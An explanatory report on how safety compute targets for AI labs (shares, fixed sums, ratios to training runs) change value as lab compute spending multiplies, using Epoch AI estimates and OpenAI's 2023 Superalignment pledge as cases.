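# Percentage or fixed-sum targets for AI safety resources as AI capital spending grows

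## The forms a safety resource target can take, and what growth does to each

A safety resource target is an amount of money, computing power or staff time that an AI developer promises, or is asked, to devote to safety. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a safety program. The same year, a group of senior researchers urged companies and governments to put at least one third of their AI research and development funding into safety and ethical use (Insurance Journal, 2023). Other targets name a sum in dollars, or tie safety work to the size of the model in training. Public argument tends to focus on the figure, but the form of the target also matters because AI developers' computing budgets multiply within a year or two. At that pace, two targets worth the same amount at signing can differ 27-fold three years later.

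### Why ask for a quantity

Most of these targets concern compute, or computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economics paper on slowing AI development, defines it as specialized chips plus the data centers and electricity that run them. A lab has three broad uses for compute: serving customers, which means running finished models on paid requests; capability research, the experiments and training that lead to stronger models; and safety research, which tries to lower the chance that those models do damage. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes these uses as shares that sum to one, so every hour of chip time for safety research comes out of the other two. A company has strong reasons to protect both, because customers bring in revenue and capability research keeps the company level with its rivals.

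A general promise to take safety seriously does little against that pressure, and outsiders cannot easily tell when a company has dropped it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, for which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The reviewers relied largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, and four of the companies did not answer the institute's survey. A numeric target would give such reviewers a specific commitment to hold a company to.

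Compute suits this purpose better than most inputs. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors could verify, now or in the near future, the amount of compute and how it is divided between training models and running them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects in its set of proposals *How to pace the US frontier* that regulators will find it very difficult to separate safety research from capability research, because companies know more about their own work and most research will probably mix the two. An auditor could therefore check a lab's total compute fairly easily but would struggle to check the share the lab labels "safety."

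Compute is also useful in itself, apart from its value as evidence. The AI Futures Project notes that some safety research needs a lot of it, either for experiments done in advance or for monitoring models while they run. Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that policy can steer AI by shifting resources toward safe and beneficial uses. That argument became more pressing in July 2026, when over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, by the think tank IFP's count, called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, meaning to delay it deliberately. If a lab slows its capability research, someone has to decide how to use the chips that this frees up.

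One objection to compute targets is that they measure the resources a lab puts into safety research rather than the results. A lab can meet its target with badly chosen experiments, or fall short and still have found an important fix that needed little compute. The AI Futures Project partly accepts this objection. It likes compute rules because they are "quantitative and verifiable," but it would prefer a direct limit on the risk each company creates, if regulators could make that work. The main argument for a resource target is that it gives regulators something to count until better measures of risk exist.

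### The parts of a target

Any target has to specify what counts as safety work, the base, the unit, the period and the start date. Many leave at least one of these open, and each gap lets a company interpret the target in its own favor.

Definitions of safety work vary in breadth. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* counts alignment (trying to give models the goals their developers intended), interpretability (studying a model's inner workings), and model testing. The researchers' 2023 call also included ethical use. Monitoring deployed models is harder to classify because it guards against harm but is also an ordinary cost of running a product. If the definition is broad enough, a company can meet its target by relabeling work it already does.

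A share target is a percentage of some base, and a company's accounts offer several candidates. Capital spending goes on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Operating spending covers what a company uses up within the year, including salaries, electricity and rent for other companies' machines. A firm that buys chips for $60 million and writes them off evenly over six years records capital spending of $60 million in the first year and an expense of $10 million in each of the six. A firm that rents the same chips records only the rent. The choice of base matters because the companies that use AI chips often don't own them. According to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, some leading developers mainly rent from cloud companies, while developers inside larger technology groups receive an allocation from the parent. Ten percent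 of capital spending would be almost nothing at a lab that rents everything, while the same percentage at the company it rents from would be based partly on chips the lab never uses.

A percentage target can also use a narrower base than a lab's total compute. One such base is research compute, which covers experiments, training and other development work but not serving customers. For a lab that spends half its compute on research, 10 percent of research compute is 5 percent of the total, so a reader who misses the word "research" will overstate the target by a factor of two. A training run, the computation that produces one model by adjusting its internal parameters on data, is narrower still. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, explain that before the final run, companies pay for trial runs at various scales, machine-generated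 training data, and models they never release. At all three companies they examined, final runs used less than half of research and development compute.

Inference means running a finished model. External inference serves customers, and internal inference serves the company's own staff and software agents. Internal inference makes the base of a percentage target hard to define. When an AI agent writes code for the next model, the chips are running inference for research, so the same hours count as inference if sorted by technique and as research if sorted by purpose. The gap between the two counts will presumably widen as labs hand more of their research to AI agents.

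A target can be set in dollars, chip-hours or staff. Dollars are the easiest for an outsider to read. A chip-hour, one chip working for one hour, is closer to what researchers actually need. A staff target doesn't measure how many chips the staff have, and there is more than one way to count them. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the standard guide to measuring research, distinguishes headcount from full-time equivalents. Twenty engineers who each give a quarter of their time to safety are twenty by headcount and five by full-time equivalent.

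Converting between units takes assumptions. Denain and Wu use this formula to turn the arithmetic operations in a training run (FLOP, in the field's shorthand) into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The cost of a given number of operations depends on a chip's hourly price and its utilization, the fraction of its theoretical speed that the work achieves. At 35 percent utilization and $1.50 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second takes about 800,000 chip-hours and costs $1.2 million. At 15 percent and $3.00, the same run takes nearly 1.9 million chip-hours and costs $5.6 million. Both pairs of values are within the ranges that Denain and Wu assume for the main stage of training. They add that experiments usually achieve lower utilization than final runs, because of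 failed jobs, debugging and waiting. A dollar of safety experiments may therefore buy fewer operations than a dollar of final training, and a target counted in operations would be harder for a safety team to meet than the same target in chip-hours.

The period a target covers matters because budgets grow so fast within it. Suppose a lab with budgets of 100, 300 and 900 in three successive years promises to spend 10 percent on safety "over three years," which comes to 130. The lab could keep its promise by spending nothing on safety for two years and then 130 in the last, about 14 percent of that year's budget. A yearly or quarterly minimum would prevent this. The start date matters most when a target refers to what a company owns on a given day. For the same lab, choosing a day one year later triples the amount.

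### Five forms

Consider a lab with a compute budget of 100 units in its first year, measured in some constant unit of computing work. The budget triples every year. Its largest training run takes 20 units at the start and doubles every year. Tripling is not an extravagant assumption. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at 2.5 times a year, and growth in the cost of training leading models at 3.5 times. Now let the lab accept one of five targets, each worth 10 units in the first year:

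- A share of a running total: 10 percent of each year's compute budget.
- A share of a stock fixed on one date: 10 percent of the yearly computing capacity that the lab has on the start date.
- An absolute sum: 10 units a year.
- A ratio to a training run: half as much compute as the lab's largest run so far.
- A mixed rule: the greater of 10 units and 10 percent of the year's budget.

A share of a fixed stock is stated as a percentage but behaves like an absolute sum, because purchases after the set date do not enter the calculation. Unlike with a plain sum, outsiders cannot work out the amount without knowing how much compute the company held on that date. The amount also depends on whether "compute" means machines or machine time. Ten percent of the chips yields 10 units every year for as long as the chips last, whereas 10 percent of a block of chip-hours already under contract yields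 10 units once, or 2.5 a year if the lab spreads them over four years. The example here uses the first reading, which is more generous.

Tying a duty to a training run has precedent in regulation. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) discusses a proposed international agreement that would prohibit runs above 10²² operations from going undeclared and ban those above 10²⁴. These are thresholds for permission, whereas a ratio would use the same measurement to set an amount of safety work. The mixed rule combines percentage minimums and absolute minimums, which the AI Futures Project lists separately in its catalog of possible rules.

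### What three years of growth does

If a base starts at B and grows by a factor g each year, it stands at B × g^t after t years. A fixed sum A then represents this share of it:

A / (B × g^t)

With A = 10, B = 100 and g = 3, the share after three years is 10 / 2,700, or 0.37 percent.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Share of budget in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | |
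| 10 percent of each year's budget | 10 | 30 | 90 | 270 | 10% |
| 10 percent of start-date capacity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.37% |
| Fixed sum of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.37% |
| Half the largest run | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 3.0% |
| Greater of 10 and 10 percent | 10 | 30 | 90 | 270 | 10% |

A fixed sum's share of the budget starts shrinking immediately and halves each time the budget doubles, which takes about seven and a half months when the budget triples every year. This lab's sum falls below 1 percent of the budget shortly after its second anniversary. Indexing the sum to consumer prices barely helps. At 3 percent inflation, it reaches 10.9 units in year three, or 0.40 percent of the budget.

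The formula extends to any target that grows at its own rate. If the target amount grows by a factor of h each year and the base grows by a factor of g, a starting share s becomes s × (h/g)^t after t years. A fixed sum has h = 1. A running share has h = g, so its percentage stays the same, but as Gan puts it, "a constant share is a growing amount of compute."

When the target is a ratio to a training run, the safety share of the budget depends on whether runs grow faster or slower than the rest of the budget. In the example they grow more slowly, so the share falls from 10 percent to about 3. Runs could also grow faster. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, twice the growth factor for chip sales. Neither figure describes the budget of any single lab, so the comparison is only suggestive. If this lab's largest run had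 grown fivefold a year, half of it would come to 1,250 units in year three, or 46 percent of the budget. That growth could not continue, because the run would already take 2,500 of the lab's 2,700 units. Still, the example shows that the drafter of a ratio has little control over the resulting share, while the lab has a lot, because it decides how to divide its work between one big run and many smaller ones.

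From the start through year three, the lab's budget totals 4,000 units. Of this, the running share gives safety 400, the ratio 150 and the fixed sum 40. To match the running share with a level annual sum, the lab would have to spend 100 a year, which is its entire first-year budget. But two thirds of the running share's total arrives in the final year. Someone who thinks early safety work is worth more, because its findings protect every later model, has a reason to combine the share with a minimum sum that exceeds it in the early years. Here a minimum of 10 would never exceed the share, but a minimum of 40 would in the first two years.

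Whether safety work needs more resources as the budget grows probably depends on the task. Monitoring has to keep up with the volume of inference, and tests on the newest model cost more as models get larger. But a fixed program of experiments on small models might need about as much compute in year three as it did at the start. For that kind of work, a fall to 0.37 percent of the budget would not be a failure.

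### When the budget shrinks

Growth makes the running share look better than it is, so the table below shows what happens when the lab's budget halves. The timing matters a good deal. The budget falls either right after the start, from 100 to 50, or after three years of growth, from 2,700 to 1,350. The ratio still refers to the largest run so far.

| | Budget falls to 50 | Budget falls to 1,350 |
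|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of each year's budget | 5 (10%) | 135 (10%) |
| Start-date share or fixed sum | 10 (20%) | 10 (0.74%) |
| Half the largest run so far | 10 (20%) | 80 (5.9%) |
| Greater of 10 and 10 percent | 10 (20%) | 135 (10%) |

The running share cuts safety work in proportion to everything else. In the early slump, the fixed sum and the mixed rule both hold safety work at its old level. In the late slump, the fixed sum still pays its 10 units, but that amount had become trivial long before. The mixed rule does no better than the running share, because the lab outgrew the minimum in its first year. The minimum would apply again only if the budget fell below 100, a drop of more than 96 percent. So a "greater of" clause protects safety work in a contraction only if someone keeps raising the sum.

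One way to do that is to replace the fixed minimum with last year's amount. Under a rule of "10 percent or last year's amount, whichever is greater," safety work in the late slump stays at 270 units, a fifth of the smaller budget. If the budget halves again, safety work takes two fifths. A company in that much trouble would press hard to renegotiate, and a promise it is sure to break may protect safety work less than one that lets it fall by, say, a quarter a year.

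The ratio holds up reasonably well in both cases, but only because the rule uses the largest run so far. If it used the largest run of the current year, a lab short of money could postpone its next big model and owe almost nothing.

### A sum in dollars and a sum in chip-hours

The fixed sum so far has been a quantity of compute, but most absolute targets are set in dollars, and the two behave differently when the price of compute changes. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023 after inflation, or 45 percent before adjusting for it. If a unit of compute costs one dollar at the start of the example and performance per dollar grows 45 percent a year, a fixed 10 dollars buys about 30 units in year three, or 1.1 percent of the lab's compute. A fixed 10 units is still 0.37 percent, and by then it costs the lab only about $3.30.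 Under a fixed quantity of compute, the company therefore keeps the savings from falling prices. Under a fixed dollar sum, falling prices slow the erosion, but the sum still loses almost nine tenths of its original share.

That trend is an average over uneven years. By Epoch AI's figures, performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. The trend also describes purchase prices, and a lab that rents its compute faces a different market. SemiAnalysis, a firm that surveys buyers and sellers of compute, reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that the price of renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Only months earlier, most of the market had expected rents on older chips to drop. A safety team with a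 fixed budget of $10 million could rent 5.9 million chip-hours at the first price and 4.3 million at the second, so it would have lost over a quarter of its compute in five months without anyone deciding to cut it.

A dollar target meant to secure compute therefore needs to specify a price for compute, and the choice of price matters. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October price of $2.74 from an index of actual deals and a median advertised rate of $3.53 for about the same week. Ten million dollars buys 3.6 million H100 hours at the first price and 2.8 million at the second.

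A target set in chip-hours has its own loophole, since chips differ in speed. A lab that promises its safety team a million chip-hours without specifying the chip can meet the target with its oldest machines. Epoch AI converts chip-hours to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, by comparing how many 8-bit operations per second each chip is rated to perform. By this measure, an hour on Nvidia's newer GB200 is worth about two and a half hours on an H100.

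## The AI buildout of 2025 and 2026: what a percentage would be a percentage of

The lab in the examples above had one compute budget, but real companies have several widely different figures that could fairly be called AI spending. In 2026 the largest cloud companies are on course for about $770 billion of capital spending, while OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute. Ten percent of the cloud companies' figure would be about $77 billion, which is $27 billion more than OpenAI's entire planned compute spending.

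### Capital spending

News coverage of the AI boom usually quotes the combined capital spending of the "hyperscalers," the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the 2026 total at nearly $700 billion. By June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected $770 billion for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027. The two counts may not cover the same companies. Epoch AI's projection for the first quarter, $155.1 billion, was within 1 percent of the $156.1 billion the companies actually spent. Spending at that rate would total only $624 billion for the year, so the full-year forecast depends on spending continuing to rise.

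Publicly traded companies report their capital spending every quarter, so a percentage based on it wouldn't depend on a lab's word. That might make capital spending a suitable base for an industry-wide levy that pays into a common safety fund, but it is a poor base for a target that binds a single lab.

Some of the money buys no computing power this year because, as Axios notes, it goes to data center leases and power contracts for future capacity or to the upkeep of existing systems. Much of the computing power that the rest buys does not go to frontier labs. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Some of the remainder supports companies' existing businesses. Meta, for example, said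 early in 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, which includes the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users.

The hyperscalers' capital spending has also been growing more slowly than the labs' compute spending. It has been rising about 70 percent a year, while compute spending has grown roughly threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If those rates held for two years, a safety fund tied to capital spending would grow 2.9-fold, while OpenAI's compute spending would grow ninefold and Anthropic's sixteenfold. The ratio of the fund to OpenAI's compute spending would fall to about a third of its original level, and its ratio to Anthropic's would fall to less than a fifth.

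### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend on compute

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI gave the figures in gigawatts of electricity, and Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. Press reports of OpenAI's cloud bills provide a separate series of figures in dollars.

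| OpenAI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity at year-end | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW | 5–6 GW (outside forecasts) |
| H100-equivalents at year-end | 103,000 | 386,000 | 1.74 million | about 7 million (if they quadruple again) |
| Compute spending during the year | – | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | about $50 billion (planned) |

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the $50 billion figure in testimony. It is a plan, and the other two entries for 2026 are forecasts, so the 2026 column is less certain than the rest.

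In 2025, OpenAI's spending grew 2.4-fold, its power capacity 3.2-fold and its computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, 4.5-fold. These figures differ because newer chips do more computing per watt and per dollar, and because a year's spending averages over months when the company had fewer machines. The difference matters a lot for an absolute target. A safety team that had received a tenth of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2024, and kept exactly that amount, would have had 2.2 percent of the total a year later. A team with a fixed budget of $680 million, a tenth of 2024's spending, would have had 4.2 percent of 2025's spending.

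A target that starts mid-year needs values between these year-end points, and OpenAI's disclosed series begins only at the end of 2023. Extending 2024's growth rate back six months gives about 53,000 H100-equivalents for mid-2023. Assuming smooth growth between year-ends gives about 200,000 for mid-2024, 820,000 for mid-2025 and 3.5 million for mid-2026, more than a 60-fold increase in three years. The mid-2023 estimate is the least reliable, partly because OpenAI appears to have rounded its power figures to the nearest 0.1 gigawatt, so "0.2" could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25. Nvidia's AI sales also rose more than fourfold in 2023, so growth that year may have been unusually fast, in which case the mid-2023 figure should be lower.

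Anthropic started smaller and has grown faster. It spent $433 million on compute in 2023, a reported $2.5 billion in 2024, a reported $6.8 billion in 2025, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the trend at fourfold growth a year, but the rate has varied. Spending grew almost sixfold in 2024 and 2.7-fold in 2025. The filing figures in Sacra's *Anthropic* put spending for the first nine months of 2026 at $18.8 billion, 4.3 times the amount for the same months of 2025.

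Part of the latest jump reflects higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its third-quarter bill, on compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic says in its amended prospectus that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. A target set as a share of dollars is therefore ambiguous about how much compute it provides. Suppose, for illustration, that the premium is 50 percent. Ten percent of the quarter's spending, $986 million, would then buy about 12 percent of the quarter's compute if the company booked its safety team's work against the long-term contracts, but 8 percent if it booked the work against the short-term ones.

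Anthropic's future commitments are another possible base, and a far larger one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives the total as about $895.4 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure. Ten percent of that would be $89.5 billion, more than twice what the company now spends on compute in a year. But the payments run as late as 2045. Sacra reports that only $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and ten percent of that is $7.0 billion. A twenty-year lease also enlarges this base on the day it is signed, long before anyone can run an experiment on the machines. Any target based on compute a company has "committed to" or "secured" therefore needs to specify which years it covers.

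### Owning chips and using them

Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all of the hardware they run on, sometimes through elaborate arrangements. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one in which investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this deal. The company uses the money to buy racks of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Other companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers for the racks at five sites. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the data centers and supply the capacity to Anthropic. In total, nearly $50 billion of borrowing pays for equipment and buildings that are intended for Anthropic but bought or built by other companies.

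SpaceX is an even more awkward case because it owns data centers, develops its own AI models and rents capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's deals with SpaceX give it access to as much as $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The deals include all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

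If SpaceX owed 10 percent of what it owns and Anthropic owed 10 percent of what it uses, Colossus 1 would count toward both totals, and the two companies together would owe 60,000 H100-equivalents for one building. If each company could choose its own definition, SpaceX could exclude Colossus 1 because it doesn't use it, Anthropic could exclude it because it doesn't own it, and neither would owe anything for it. A target based on use avoids both problems if every company applies it, and it puts the duty on the company that decides what the chips do. However, use is much harder to observe from outside than ownership.

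### How well outsiders can estimate use

Epoch AI's AI Chip Users project tries to do this for five developers. For a lab that rents its chips, the calculation starts from electrical power. Epoch AI takes OpenAI's 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025, allows for rounding and for doubt about whether the figure includes cooling and other overheads, and divides the result among chip models in proportion to Nvidia's sales. The resulting estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A check based on the reported cloud bill and typical rental prices gave 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when power gives 384,000 and spending gives 506,000.

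The estimate for Anthropic starts from a guess by its rival OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Perhaps Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it, since many of its chips are Amazon and Google designs that cost less than Nvidia's. Under either explanation, a target set in dollars would give a different result from one set in chips.

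For a lab inside a larger company, Epoch AI starts with the parent company's compute and estimates the lab's share. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 69 percent were running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that Google DeepMind accounts for 35 percent of that half, through business customers who use the Gemini models, and 57 percent of the other half. That gives Google DeepMind 46 percent of the running compute, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents. Only the even split between cloud and everything else comes from Google, and Epoch AI says the estimate involves "significant guesswork." It describes its assumption about how Meta divides compute between its AI lab and its recommendation systems as "pretty rough."

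| Developer | Compute in use, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Ten percent of that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 125,000–219,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 101,000–255,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 84,000–172,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 61,000–164,000 |
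| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 55,000–70,000 |

These ranges are too wide to check whether a company meets a percentage target. If Google DeepMind announced that it used 130,000 H100-equivalents for safety research, an outsider could not tell whether that was 5 percent of its compute or 13 percent. The estimates are good enough to detect when a company falls far short of a target, and to show how fast a base is growing.

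Some of the uncertainty about a lab's total compute is about definitions, so better data would not remove it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to the labs' models through their own cloud services, and the compute this uses could be counted as the lab's or the cloud provider's. Anthropic pays for the machines and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the machines Microsoft used to sell its models, and took a 20 percent share of the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting, so its total for Anthropic includes this compute and its total for OpenAI probably does not. It thinks the choice could change either estimate by 10 to 25 percent. Two labs that each pledged "10 percent of total compute" could therefore owe amounts that differ by that much because of accounting alone.

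### What the labs use it for

The most detailed public breakdown of a frontier lab's compute spending is for OpenAI in 2024. According to the press reports Epoch AI used, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years." Epoch AI assumes two years, so it estimates that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates research from training, Epoch AI adds this $2 billion to the $3 billion for training and counts all $5 billion as research compute. If it had assumed three years, the total would have been $6 billion.

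Of that $5 billion, only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The most expensive run was probably GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI assumes it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends multiply to $130 million, the high ends to $1.2 billion, and the geometric midpoints to about $390 million. Most of the remaining $4.5 billion or so went to experiments and other work surrounding the final runs.

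The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. They also leave out the machines Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. The general pattern seems more reliable than the exact numbers, because Denain and Wu found something similar at two much smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their finances to go public. Final runs took 12.3 percent of research compute at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax.

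Research fell from about 74 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to roughly half in 2025, as serving customers took a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that research's share was slightly higher at Anthropic in 2025, at about 60 percent, with $4.1 billion going to research and development and $2.7 billion to inference. The split for 2026 is less clear, because the compute expense in Anthropic's accounts covers both research and serving customers, and because agent work that can count as either research or inference is growing quickly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

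### Ten percent of one company

OpenAI's figures are complete enough to show how much the choice of base matters. The 2025 spending total comes from the *Financial Times*, as reported by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. The other figures are Epoch AI's estimates or reported figures that Epoch AI relies on, except the cost of the largest run, which is the midpoint calculated above.

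| Base | 2024 | Ten percent | 2025 | Ten percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spending | – | – | $34 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Research and development expenses | – | – | $19 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Total compute | $6.8 billion | $680 million | $16.3 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $500 million | about $8 billion | about $800 million |
| Final runs of released models | about $500 million | $50 million | – | – |
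| Largest single run | about $390 million | $39 million | – | – |

In 2024, "10 percent" could have meant $680 million or $39 million, a 17-fold difference, depending on what it was a percentage of. If OpenAI had spent $500 million of compute on safety that year, its press office could correctly have said that safety received as much as all of the company's final training runs combined, and a critic could just as correctly have said that it received 7 percent of the company's compute.

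"Research budget" is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI's research and development expenses in 2025 were more than twice its spending on research compute, because they also include salaries and other costs. A target set as a percentage of the research budget would therefore be more than twice as large as the same percentage of research compute. Safety staff salaries would count toward the budget target but not the compute target.

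The possible bases also grow at different rates. Between 2024 and 2025, 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute rose from $500 million to about $800 million, but it fell from 7.4 percent of the company's total compute to 4.9 percent. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the safety work is for. If the worry is that capability research will produce a dangerous model, safety research should arguably keep pace with capability research, and more chatbot use is no reason for it to grow. Work to prevent misuse, or failures among a billion users, does grow with usage, and research compute is too small a base for it.

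A target set as a fraction of the compute used to train a company's newest flagship model can fall while the company's research spending rises. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, while its spending on research compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Falling prices

A budget in dollars buys chip-hours, but a safety team often wants the work that a model does on those chips, and the price of that work has fallen sharply. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has been falling about 13-fold a year. Better hardware explains only a little of this. If chips deliver 45 percent more performance per dollar each year, the remaining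 factor of about nine comes from better models, more efficient software and possibly thinner profit margins.

For some safety work, a fall like that means a fixed sum buys more each year. A fund of $10 million a year might pay for a model of some fixed ability to read transcripts and flag signs of misconduct. If the money covers a million transcripts in the first year, it covers 13 million in the second and 169 million in the third. A target set in chip-hours also benefits from some of the same improvements. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the rated speed of its AI chips grew 2.6-fold. On those averages, a fixed number of H100-equivalents could do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work by the end of the year.

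Experiments on the newest models get no such discount. A team that trains models or studies their inner workings spends most of its money renting chips, so the recent jump in H100 rental prices raises its costs. The same fixed sum can therefore buy 13 times as much for one safety team and a quarter less for another.

Even the transcript readers gain less than it seems, because cheaper models also produce more to read. Axios reports that AI use is growing faster than compute costs are falling, so total spending keeps rising. Suppose a lab triples its inference spending in a year when each unit of output becomes 13 times cheaper. The lab now produces 39 times as much output, but the fixed fund can pay for reading only 13 times as much. The fraction read therefore drops to a third of what it was, as it would have if prices had stayed the same.

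## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the compute it had secured

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety in July 2023. By the estimates above, its computing capacity grew more than 60-fold over the next three years. On July 5, 2023, the company announced a new research team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years.

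OpenAI stated the pledge twice in its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In the first paragraph, the company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort." Later, it said it was dedicating the same compute "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment."

The phrase "to date" limited the pledge to compute OpenAI had secured by the day of the announcement, which made it a fixed amount written as a percentage. OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had that day, so outsiders could not convert the percentage into a number of chips.

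The pledge was easy to mistake for a larger one. The South China Morning Post reported that the project would take up a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and described the base as the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years," which could be taken to include future purchases. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes a tweet by Leike saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount." That was true in July 2023, but whether it stayed true depended on how fast OpenAI grew.

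### What the wording left open

The announcement contained no schedule. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a *Fortune* investigation, Kahn (2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate its share. The pledge might have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent each year, or even 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

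The pledge amounts to either 20 percent or 5 percent a year, depending on whether "compute" means machines or machine time.

Delivering the compute late would have made some sense, because OpenAI's plan needed the most compute at the end. The company intended to build an AI system about as good as a person at alignment research, and then to use "vast amounts of compute" to run it at scale. Before that, the team had to develop a training method and check the resulting model. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose, to test whether its techniques would catch them. A fixed amount of compute suits such a plan badly, because by the time the automated researcher was ready, a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 would be a small part of its total.

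The word "secured" was also ambiguous. OpenAI rented nearly all its compute, so it could secure capacity by signing a contract, long before the machines were running. It has since used the word in roughly that way. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI writes that it committed in January 2025 to "securing" 10 gigawatts of US infrastructure by 2029 and has already surpassed that. At the end of 2025 it was running 1.9 gigawatts. If "secured" had the same meaning in 2023, the 20 percent applied partly to data centers that did not yet exist, and the pledge could have amounted to several times a fifth of the compute then running.

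The pledge also left unclear who would get the compute. The first paragraph refers to "this effort" right after announcing the new team, so a member of Superalignment could reasonably have read it as a budget. The later passage dedicates the compute to a problem, calls the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" on that problem, and adds that the company expects many teams to contribute. A finance officer could have read that as permission to spend the compute elsewhere.

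### What the team received

Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, and all of them said the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said its allocation came out of the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter.

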